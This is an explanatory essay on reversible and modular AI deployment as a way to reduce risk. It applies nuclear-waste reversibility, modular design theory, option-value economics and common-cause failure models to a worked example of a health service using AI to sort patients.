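# Reversible and modular AI deployment as a way to reduce risk

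## What it means for an AI deployment to be reversible and modular

Reversible and modular deployment is a strategy for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). An organisation that follows it prefers several smaller, separable AI systems to one concentrated system, and commitments it can undo to those it cannot. Deployment means putting an AI system to work for real users or in real operations, with whatever access to records, other software and money the organisation gives it. The reasoning is older than AI, since the case for building in separable parts comes from the study of complex systems and from the computer industry, and one of the more careful accounts of keeping decisions reversible comes from the debate over burying radioactive waste.

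The strategy is based on the claims that several smaller systems are safer than a single large one and that reversible commitments are safer than irreversible ones. These claims need separate evidence because a deployment can have one property without the other. A company may run everything on one AI system that it could drop tomorrow, while a country may have fifty separate systems and now be unable to do without any of them.

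Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it exactly or train it further. Many developers keep the file and sell access to a hosted service, where users send requests to the developer's machines, which run the model and return only the answer. Others publish the file in what is called an open-weights release, and nobody can recall it afterwards. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a browser or a bank account, that let it carry out a series of actions as well as produce text.

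An imaginary health service uses an AI system to sort the 10,000 people who contact it each day. The system reads their written symptoms and sorts them by urgency, from those who need an ambulance to those who can wait a month. Nurses used to do this, taking about ten minutes per patient. The service can use one model for the whole country, or it can let each of five regions run its own system for 2,000 patients a day.

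### Stopping, undoing and returning

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, treats a new technology as an experiment in society, as several earlier writers had done and as the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed for nuclear energy in 2011. Some important facts about a technology emerge only after it is introduced, so the people in charge may learn that they should end the experiment. Economists call the extra value of being able to act on such learning quasi-option value. Bergen therefore argues that a technology is reversible only if people can stop its further development and deployment and can undo its undesirable outcomes. In an article on geological disposal, the burial of high-level nuclear waste in deep rock, Bergen puts the first condition in practical terms by asking whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to an alternative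 if problems arose.

An AI deployment is reversible to the extent that its operator can stop the system, undo what it did and return to the earlier way of working, each at a stated cost and within a stated time. A hospital manager, for example, would want to distinguish being able to switch a system off from having something to replace it.

Suppose an update makes the national model underrate chest pain, and a doctor notices only after three days. Stopping the model takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Undoing its work means reviewing 30,000 patients, which takes 5,000 hours of staff time at ten minutes each, and the review comes too late for a patient who had a heart attack at home in the meantime. Going back to sorting patients by hand takes some 1,670 hours of nursing a day, or about 210 nurses on eight-hour shifts. If those nurses still work for the service, it can switch back the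 next morning. If it let them go two years ago, hiring and training replacements will take months, and the managers may well decide to turn the faulty model back on. By contrast, nobody could switch off every copy of an open-weights spelling corrector, but each of its mistakes takes only a few keystrokes to fix.

Bergen ranks four ways of undoing harm by how close they come to starting over:

- Remediation removes the source of the trouble and lets the surrounding system recover by its own workings, as when the health service withdraws the update and a slightly disordered waiting list sorts itself out within a week.
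- Reconstruction also removes the source, but people have to rebuild the earlier state, here by reviewing the 30,000 cases.
- Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it, for instance by barring the model from any case that mentions chest pain.
- Compensation pays those whom nothing else can help.

Bergen advises exhausting each option before falling back on the next, and planning for remediation and reconstruction while the technology is still in development, because otherwise nobody can count on them later.

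Geological disposal does poorly on both of Bergen's conditions. It contains the waste without eliminating it, and retrieval gets harder as the repository fills. After final closure, perhaps a century after the first waste goes in, retrieval is no longer realistic. Bergen discusses Barthe's objection that the reasons for wanting the waste back, such as a leak or a better treatment, become more likely with time, while the ability to retrieve it shrinks. Abandoning the policy is also hard. In the United States, a National Research Council report recommended burial in 1957, Congress narrowed the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, and the Obama administration gave that site up in 2011. Burial is still the country's preferred solution, although it has never had a working civil repository. Bergen concludes that laws, research programmes and shared values can produce lock-in,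 a state that is very hard or impossible to leave, even when hardly any machinery has been installed. A health service could become locked in before it had used its model on many patients, if the law already required AI sorting and nursing schools had stopped teaching students to sort patients themselves.

Provisions for going back can also make people commit more deeply. In its report on a conference, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2019) said that "selecting technologies that are as reversible as possible is a prudent approach". Bergen criticizes the agency's earlier framework for nuclear waste because it made the steps within burial reversible but not the choice of burial itself. Making the waste retrievable for a while answered some of the critics, which reduced the pressure to develop alternatives. An AI supplier's promise of a quick return to the previous version could have the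 same effect on a buyer.

In Bergen's account, reversibility is a matter of degree and depends more on what people in a given setting can do than on the artefact. The same sorting model is reversible in a region that keeps its nurses and close to irreversible in a neighbouring region that does not. Cost is the natural measure of reversibility, and *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) likewise defines irreversible decisions by the expected cost of reversing them. Reversal can also be partial. The French utility EDF replaced gas-graphite reactors with pressurised-water reactors as the country's main type, but France remained as committed to nuclear power as before. Similarly, a health service that switches to another supplier's model but still has no nurses has reversed its choice of supplier while still relying on a model.

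Bergen's two conditions can also conflict. Transmutation, a treatment under development, might cut the lifetime of the waste to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. This would improve the ability to undo, but transmutation needs large, complex plants that could themselves lock a country in. Bergen calls this the reversibility paradox. Bergen also notes that a technology needs some stability to work at all, so the most reversible arrangement is rarely the best one.

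### Parts that interact little

A modular system is made of parts that interact little, so one part can fail or be replaced while the rest keep working. The idea that a failure can stay in one part owes much to the social scientist Herbert Simon, who in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak compared with those within each subsystem, but not negligible.

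Simon's example of a nearly decomposable system is a building with perfect insulation in its outer walls, good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is almost uniform. Simon represented the coupling as a matrix of coefficients r_ij, where r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. In a nearly decomposable system, one can arrange the matrix so that all the large coefficients lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and no coefficient outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on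 the others only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

Modularity helps with reversibility because weak coupling gives people more time to stop a system before its problems spread. A region that can stop its sorting system within an hour can contain a problem that would take days to reach other regions, but not one that would reach them in minutes.

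Simon's better-known illustration concerns two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds his in one piece, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. If the chance of interruption is one per cent at each part, Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts (0.99 to the power 1,000), while Hora finishes nine in ten of the subassemblies he starts. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he loses only about five parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Simon estimated that Tempus would take roughly 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

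Simon acknowledged that near-decomposability is a demanding property. He thought it common in nature and society but saw an important exception in the economy, where consumption has strong links to almost every other sector. A national ambulance fleet would have similar links across the health service, so five regional systems that all call on it would affect one another, however separate they look. Simon also noted that telephone wires permit strong interactions between distant places, so a map of regions is little guide to how modular a service is. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his later work, raises the further difficulty of non-linearity. Where effects are out of proportion to their causes, a link that is weak on an ordinary day can still carry a large disturbance.

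*Design Rules* (Baldwin and Clark, 2000) gives the fullest treatment of the idea that people can replace one part and leave the rest alone. It attributes the computer industry's growth to building complex products from smaller subsystems that different people can design independently. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes hidden modules, whose inner workings do not affect design decisions elsewhere, from visible modules, which embody the design rules that everyone else must follow. In the five-region service, each region's model could be a hidden module. The urgency scale and the format of patient records would be design rules, and changing either would require all five regions to change at once.

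Designers can swap a hidden module for a better one later, and Clark and Baldwin value that freedom as a financial option. To a first approximation:

value of the modular design = sum of the modules' net option values − cost of creating the modular architecture

A module's net option value depends on its technical potential, the cost of running independent experiments on it, and how visible it is to the rest of the design. This value can be negative, in which case designers should not split the product. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) describes a continuing debate between modular and integrated design, so the case for modularity is disputed even in ordinary engineering. These valuations are meant to improve products, not safety. However, Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, list accommodating future uncertainty as one of three purposes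 of modularity, and a part that designers can replace later is a small reversible commitment.

A system can pass Baldwin and Clark's test for modularity and fail Simon's. For example, five regional models behind a standard connection are easy to replace one by one. But if each model also redirects patients to whichever region reports the shortest queue, an error in one region can move patients all over the country within the hour.

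### Copies, variants and separately built systems

Parts can also fail together without interacting. If the five regions each run a copy of the same model on their own machines, they don't need to exchange anything, so they are almost completely separate by Simon's test. But all five copies have the same weights, so a flaw in how the model handles chest pain is present in every region from the first day. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Running separate copies protects against local problems, such as a power cut or an operator's mistake in one region, but not against a fault in the model itself.

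Each region makes its variant by training the same model further on its own patients' records. This training may fix a flaw in one region's variant but not in another's, and the regions will seldom know in advance which variants still have it.

Separately built systems have different developers and training data, and they run on different machines. Only this arrangement comes close to five independent systems, and even these may be trained on the same medical literature, or their developers may rent computing from the same company. An official who reports that the country has "five AI systems" could mean any of these arrangements.

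### Four deployments on the two scales

The table shows roughly how reversible and modular four kinds of deployment are. Details of access and staffing could change any of these ratings.

| Deployment | Stop | Undo | Return | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Minutes, since the developer holds the weights | Partial, since people have acted on its answers | Easy for casual users, slow for firms that built products on it | Low: one model serves everyone |
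| Published weights | Impossible once copies have spread | Varies with the use, and nobody has a full record of uses | Each user can go back alone, but nobody can make all of them do so | Mixed: many independent operators, copies of one model |
| Payment system run by agents | Quick, but with transactions half complete | Hard once recipients have spent the money | Needs clerks and older software in working order | Low: one payment sets off others |
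| Regional pilot in the health service | Within the hour | A review of at most 2,000 patients for each day of the fault | Quick while the nurses remain | High while other regions work without it |

Bergen's scheme fits published weights least well, because its question about switching assumes that an authorised body could do it. Bergen doubts that the scheme carries over easily to technologies without central control, such as nanoparticles and genetically modified seeds, and a file copied to thousands of private computers also lacks central control. The payment system has an operator who can halt it at once, but halting it does not bring back money that has already moved through other accounts.

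The pilot does well on every count, largely because it is small and the old way of working continues around it. Extending the same model to the other four regions would turn it into the concentrated system that the strategy warns against, and nothing in the pilot's design prevents that. A related worry arose in the early 1970s, when the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed to keep high-level waste in surface stores from which it could later be retrieved. Opponents resisted the plan partly because they feared that the temporary stores would become a cheap permanent solution, and the government dropped it in 1975.

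## Why the option to reverse has value, and when it does not

Keeping the option to reverse costs money, because the health service has to pay for nurses it will not need in most years. How much it should be willing to pay depends on how likely the managers are to learn something that makes them want to reverse, and on how much harm they would then avoid. Economists worked out this calculation in the 1970s for the development of wild land. Since 2023, several economists have used it to ask how fast a society should adopt AI.

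### Quasi-option value in two periods

The idea of quasi-option value comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their problem, someone decides how much of a natural area to develop now and how much later. Development is permanent, and its later benefits are uncertain. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They all concluded that the case for delaying development is stronger when the decision-maker expects to learn more about those benefits.

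Suppose the health service is considering a new sorting model and is planning two years ahead. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model is benign, in which case it is worth 10 million euros a year. Otherwise it has a flaw that costs 20 million euros in its first year of use and 60 million in its second, when more of the service relies on it. At the end of the first year, the managers find out whether the model has the flaw. They could find this out without deploying it, by running it on old records or by watching a neighbouring country that already uses it.

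| Choice | Benign (80%) | Flawed (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now with no way back | 20 | −80 | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Deploy now and withdraw if flawed | 20 | −20 | 12 |

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the definition in a form that fits the table:

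quasi-option value = value of waiting when learning is possible − value of waiting when it is not

The quasi-option value here is 8 − 4 = 4 million, which is the 20 per cent chance of a flaw multiplied by the 20 million that the managers save by knowing about it. This figure assumes that the flaw's cost starts to accrue on the first day of use. If a flawed model instead cost 60 million in the second year regardless of when the service started using it, deploying in that year without knowing whether the model was flawed would lose 4 million on average. The managers would therefore not deploy it, so waiting without learning would be worth nothing and the quasi-option value would be 8 million.

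In the example, the managers should wait even if they forget that they will learn something, because waiting is still worth 4 million and irreversible deployment is worth 0. Forgetting matters in closer cases. If the second-year loss were 30 million, irreversible deployment would be worth 6 million. Managers who overlooked the chance to learn would value waiting at only 4 million and deploy, although waiting is worth 8 million once learning is included. Arrow and Fisher thought of quasi-option value as a tax that corrects this mistake. Charging irreversible deployment 4 million reduces its value from 6 million to 2 million, so the managers wait. Fisher and Hanemann add that quasi-option value corrects the common habit of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages and deciding everything at the start, so it should not be added as a further benefit to a calculation that already accounts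 for learning.

They also separate quasi-option value from the overall advantage of waiting, which another economist, Freeman, had confused with it. Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the worse choice. With a second-year loss of only 10 million, irreversible deployment would be worth 10 million and the managers should go ahead at once, even though the quasi-option value is still 4 million. Arrow and Fisher made the same point in 1974, when they wrote that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

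The last row of the table gives the answer to the question about the nurses. Being able to withdraw raises the value of immediate deployment from 0 to 12 million, because it removes a 20 per cent chance of losing 60 million. But waiting and learning first is worth 8 million, so the service should pay at most 4 million to keep the old way of working available. If it would learn nothing by waiting, it should pay up to 8 million. If it pays only when it goes back, it can pay five times as much, because the managers expect to go back in one case out of five.

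Withdrawing the system after a year does not recover the first year's loss. If that loss is L million, reversible deployment is worth 16 − 0.2L million, while waiting and learning is worth 8 million whatever L is. The two are equal at L = 40, and above that waiting is better, even though the managers could stop the system at the end of the year. A switch-off procedure is therefore little help in deciding whether to deploy a system whose early mistakes are very costly.

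These results assume that the choice is all or nothing, or that the benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examines more general problems and finds that the case for holding back still applies in more of them than economists had recognised. The case fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A health service that is desperately short of nurses this winter may be in that position.

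### Caution when time brings the information

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which they call a disaster. A sector using the new technology when the disaster happens may be unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Their example is secondary education, where schools may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm students' learning.

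Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes people a little more confident, and they gain this confidence at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. A sector should adopt when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × (loss from being stuck)

The left side is today's gain. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss from being stuck is the output the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output, both discounted to the present.

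Since η multiplies the whole right side, the only reason for caution in this model is the difficulty of switching back. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old. This result depends partly on the assumption that a sector able to switch back does so the moment disaster strikes and loses nothing. The model therefore omits losses like the 20 million that the health service loses before it learns of the flaw, and so overstates the value of reversible deployment.

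To estimate how fast adoption should be, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an expected wait of 20 years. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. By their formula for updating beliefs, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance that one is coming from 20 per cent to about 8, and 40 years reduce it to about 3. The best path of adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60 years.

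In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight, because Acemoglu and Lensman obtained the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all such values.

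Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use would correct this if the tax varied by sector and rose with η, the difficulty of going back. Governments may not know enough to set such a tax, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that a cruder rule can still improve on leaving firms alone. The rule bars the technology from the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until a fixed date and lets the other sectors choose freely.

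### Speed when only use brings the information

Waiting is worth 8 million to the health service only if the managers learn something in the meantime. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) does not assume that waiting brings new information. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Nobody learns anything if adoption is zero, while full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

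If adoption is reversible, the best choice is to adopt everywhere or not at all. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. Full adoption is then worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. This is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff above gives a plus.) The values b = 10 and d = 30 match the health service's first-year figures, since a flawed model then loses 20. With these values, a planner who considered only the first period would adopt if the chance of harm were below one third. Including the second period, with almost no discounting, raises the limit to about one half. Between these limits, adopting is worthwhile despite an expected first-period loss, because it shows whether the later gains are real and the planner can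 pull out if they are not.

When adoption is irreversible, using the technology still brings information, but any use that has started must continue. With the same values of b and d, full adoption is best under Gans's payoffs up to a 20 per cent chance of harm. The best first-period share falls to three quarters at a 25 per cent chance and to a little under 60 per cent at a 30 per cent chance. Gans compares each case with that of a planner who expects to learn nothing. Here, an optimist would adopt on present beliefs and a pessimist would not.

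| Source of information | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the real world | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Tests that need no adoption | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

In the "no change" case, the information arrives anyway and the planner can undo a mistake, so the decision depends on how things look today. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reaches the same conclusion about ordinary business investment, where uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible investment.

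Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where information comes from, and so about whether a society that holds back will learn anything by doing so. In both models, people are more cautious when adoption is hard to undo. Environmental economists had the same dispute in the 1980s, when Freeman and, separately, Miller and Lad pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion changes if only development can supply the information. Fisher and Hanemann agreed, but regarded the source of the information as a question of fact to settle case by case. An oil company learns whether there is oil under the seabed by drilling, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions were closer to the forest example.

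Tests before deployment can resolve some of the uncertainty about an AI system, but some can be resolved only through use. The health service can find an error about chest pain by running the model on old records, or by having it sort patients in the background while nurses make the decisions. No such test will show whether patients learn to exaggerate their symptoms once they know that a model reads them. Gans makes a similar point about schools and social media, where laboratory tests can detect a system's direct effects but not how people later adapt to it. Waiting is the better choice for flaws that tests can find, but learning about effects that depend on people's responses requires some use, so the decision is how much use to allow.

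### How much a pilot reveals

Fisher and Hanemann noticed that the answer depends on how much information a small amount of development produces. Freeman had assumed that any development at all would reveal everything. Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in step with adoption. The difference is large for the health service if it deploys the model in one of its five regions, that region cannot go back, and use is the only source of information.

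If a year in one region is certain to expose a flaw, the pilot is worth 6.4 million. That is 0.8 million from the region in the first year, plus 8 million from a benign model nationally in the second, minus 2.4 million for the chance that the region is stuck with a flawed model. If the year in one region has only a one-in-five chance of exposing the flaw, as in Gans's model, the pilot is worth 3.84 million. This is slightly less than the 4 million from waiting a year and deploying blindly, because when the model is flawed, the managers usually miss the flaw and extend the model to the whole country.

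Making the pilot reversible raises these values to 8.8 and 4.3 million, still below the 12 million from reversible deployment everywhere at once. The ranking changes when early mistakes are more expensive. With a first-year loss of 60 million instead of 20 million, a reversible pilot that is certain to reveal the flaw is worth 7.2 million, reversible deployment everywhere is worth 4 million, and waiting without learning is worth nothing. Gans's argument for speed is therefore weakest for the systems that worry people most. It also depends on society getting evidence in time to act on it, but some harms take longer than a year to appear.

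Using smaller units does not by itself make people learn faster. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one case out of 10,000, and a country has five regions with 2,000 patients a day each. One region will meet the error about once every five days and the whole country about once a day, whether the regions run their own copies or share a central system, because the rate depends on the number of patients. Small units help when they differ. Five regions that try five models can compare them after a year and keep the best, much as Baldwin and Clark's separate modules allow separate experiments, and each trial is easy to abandon. The service learns nothing about alternative designs from further copies of one model.

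Having different systems to choose from also matters after a regulator discovers a harm. Gans points out that the regulator may have nothing to switch to, because markets and scientific rewards concentrate research on a few designs. By the time the harm appears, the leading design may be too far ahead for the others to replace it. According to earlier work that Gans cites, the nuclear industry had this problem because military criteria shaped the choice of reactor types at the expense of safety and efficiency. Gans therefore favours public funding for neglected AI designs even while one design dominates use. In the health service, this would mean paying to keep a second model in working order while using the first for nearly all patients.

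### A cap on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology. People learn both from the scaling and from the passage of time, but the firm can never scale back down. The firm also gives less weight to harm, or more weight to gains, than the rest of society does, and it may know things that the regulator does not.

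Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in and charges nothing below it. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all preferences of the kind they consider.

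The idea behind the proof is that a firm that goes more slowly than the cap allows must have its own reason, such as private evidence of danger or a wish to wait for more information. Since the firm cares less about harm than society does, any reason strong enough to slow the firm also justifies the delay for society. The regulator therefore only needs to step in when the firm wants to go faster than the cap allows. For example, a national regulator might cap a supplier's sorting model at one region this year and raise the cap to three if the results are good.

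The model rules out reversal, so it gives no guidance on how much to give up for that option. It also does not set the level of the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. Their model gives some reason to be careful with that inference, because it allows new evidence to change the meaning of earlier signals. A good record at one scale may therefore count for less at the next.

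### Cheap patches and costly pivots

Developers also have to decide when to change what they have already released. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a firm that privately observes the technical and reputational state of its product and can improve it with a patch or a pivot. A patch, such as a small retraining or a price change, is cheaper and easier to reverse than a pivot, such as a new base model. Because each change has a fixed cost, the firm does best to wait until the product's state reaches a threshold and then make the whole change at once. Buhai uses this to explain why AI companies tend to alternate between quiet periods, runs of small patches and occasional large releases.

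In this model, reversibility matters because debt can lead a firm to put off a worthwhile pivot. Buhai shows that the value lost through this delay cannot exceed the expected present value of a new owner's cost of making the least reversible change after a takeover. If that change would cost the new owner 100 million in five years and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the limit is about 78 million. Modular interfaces and a reliable way to restore earlier versions would reduce the new owner's cost, and halving that cost would halve the limit. Debt causes no such loss for patches that a new owner could make for free, so Buhai predicts that the amount a firm owes will not affect their timing.

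This is a narrow point in favour of modular design. Buhai's measure of welfare is the value of the firm plus the benefit to its buyers, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. The model also treats a change as reversible if a new owner could realign the product cheaply, even if what the product did to people in the meantime cannot be undone. The predictions can at least be tested. Buhai expects companies to publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, and sets out how researchers could check this using release notes and similar documents.

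### When a way back is worth little

Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) argued in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* that when uncertainty is high, there is often reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to reverse. They were writing for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, about choices such as making its brand explicitly political or growing large. Many people outside economics have taken up their version of this advice. The general claim is difficult to dispute, but people disagree about when it should change a decision.

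MichaelA (2023) accepts the advice in a later forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, but thinks that people apply it too simply. Delay can beat acting now only if the decision-maker will know more later or the action itself will become more beneficial. In the health service example, with a second-year loss of 30 million, waiting beats irreversible deployment only if the managers learn something. If they postpone the decision without arranging any tests, they bear the cost of waiting and gain nothing from it.

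Delay can also be irreversible. If the model is benign, each year of waiting costs the service 10 million that it will never recover, and part of that sum represents patients who would have seen a doctor sooner. Sometimes the opportunity disappears because a grant expires or the only willing supplier leaves the market. In the case just described, waiting with learning is worth 8 million and irreversible deployment is worth 6 million. If there is more than a one-in-four chance that the service will be unable to deploy later, waiting is worth less than 6 million and deploying now is the better choice. Waiting can also involve permanent commitments. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis notes that money spent on specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, is often impossible to recover. The same applies to a service that builds new call centres for manual sorting while it waits.

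Some effects fade once people stop causing them, as in Bergen's remediation, and MichaelA expects this fading to matter more in most cases than active work to undo the effects. Some decisions may therefore be safer than they first appear. A confusing notice on the health service's website stops mattering soon after staff remove it, but patients who got into the habit of going straight to hospital because of a faulty model may keep doing so after the model is gone.

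The option to reverse is worth nothing if nobody will use it, however good the technical arrangements are. Let q be the probability that the managers withdraw a flawed model at the end of the first year. Reversible deployment is then worth 12q million, which equals the 12 million in the table when q = 1 and falls to zero, the value of irreversible deployment, when q = 0. Waiting while learning is better than reversible deployment whenever q is below two thirds. A supplier's promise of a one-hour rollback gives no information about q, which depends on whether anyone monitors the results, who has the authority to stop the system and what they would lose by stopping it. The Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easy to change before people know its effects and hard to change once they do, suggests that q will often fall with time.

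Some commitments are valuable because nobody can easily undo them. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms are especially sensitive to risk because they cannot recover most of what they invest. A government that wants investment therefore needs stable and credible policies. Suppose a rule requires independent testing of medical AI, and a laboratory could enter this market by buying equipment for 100 million that would earn 30 million a year for five years. If the rule is sure to last, the laboratory gains 50 million before discounting. If there is an even chance that the government repeals the rule after one year, the expected income is only 90 million and the laboratory will not invest. Keeping the option to repeal the rule would then deprive the government of the testing capacity it wanted.

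The value of being able to reverse a decision also depends on who will hold that option later. Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* notes that people usually want good measures to last but also want to be able to correct mistakes, and that more of one generally means less of the other. Future decision-makers may know more, which is a reason to let them change things, but they may also have worse values. The same tradeoff applies to limits on AI. For example, a ban on selling patients' symptom records protects patients better if a later government in need of money cannot quietly lift it.

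Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids part of this conflict. They show that, among the policies with the best guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. The policy can therefore respond to evidence without a binding commitment from the regulator, although a real regulator may face political pressures that the model leaves out.

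Binding rules can also make the option to reverse more valuable. If the health service's managers would withdraw a flawed model only half the time, reversible deployment is worth 6 million and they should wait. A contract that obliges them to withdraw the model when errors pass an agreed level could make withdrawal of a flawed model almost certain and bring the value close to 12 million. The rule would sometimes remove a benign model by mistake, losing 10 million in benefits each time. If it did so in a quarter of the cases where the model is benign, the value would fall to 10 million, still more than the value of waiting.

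## What splitting one system into several does to the odds

Splitting one AI system into several makes it much less likely that everything fails at once, but more likely that something fails somewhere. Suppose the health service has a model that passes its tests, and any sorting system, national or regional, still has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. A single national system would then fail everywhere about once in fifty years. If five regional systems fail independently, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion. But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent, so some region would have a serious failure about every ten years.

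| Regions with a failure in a given year | One national system | Five independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90.4% |
| One | 0 | 9.2% |
| Two | 0 | 0.38% |
| Three or four | 0 | 0.008% |
| All five | 2% | 0.0000003% |

Splitting the system does not affect the expected share of patients harmed by a failure, which is 2 per cent in both columns because each of the five regions has a 2 per cent chance of a failure that affects a fifth of the country. It changes how likely the regions are to fail at the same time.

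Engineers usually do sums like these for redundancy, where each unit can do the whole job alone. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with separate braking circuits, any one of which can stop it. If each circuit has a one-in-ten chance of failing, two fail together one time in 100 and three one time in 1,000. The five regional systems are not redundant, because a working system in the north can't help patients in the south unless it can take them on.

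Suppose the service pays for enough spare capacity that any four regions could handle all 10,000 patients, at 2,500 each. One regional failure would then disrupt very little, and serious trouble would require a second failure in the same period. The chance of two or more failures in a year is 0.38 per cent, about a fifth of the chance that a single national system fails. So with spare capacity, splitting reduces the expected number of patients affected as well as the bunching.

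### Failures with a common cause

Real systems seldom fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their reliability engineering lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain a joint failure by a root cause and a coupling factor. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several units to the same root cause, such as a shared design, location, procedure or maintenance crew. In their example, two pressure sensors can each break down alone, but both fail if solids plug the pipe fitting they share. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so damage there cut them all. For the regional sorting models, the root cause might be an error in a medical guideline, and the coupling factor would be that all five developers trained their models on that guideline.

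The commonest way of putting a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each unit's failures into those that strike it alone and those that have a common cause. The parameter β is the fraction with a common cause. For n systems that each fail with probability p,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, which the model assumes disables every unit. The second is the chance that all n units fail for separate reasons. With p = 2 per cent, β = 0.1 and five units, the first term is 0.2 per cent and the second is about 2 in a billion. Total failure is ten times less likely than with one national system. If the units were fully independent, it would be six million times less likely.

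| Number of systems | Chance that all fail, independent | Chance that all fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.20% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the second system. Jones (2025) reaches the same conclusion about engineering in general in a NASA presentation, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*. Jones concludes that redundancy cannot bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little. A health service with two separately built systems should therefore spend its next million on making them less alike before it buys a third. Jones recommends different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control, power or location.

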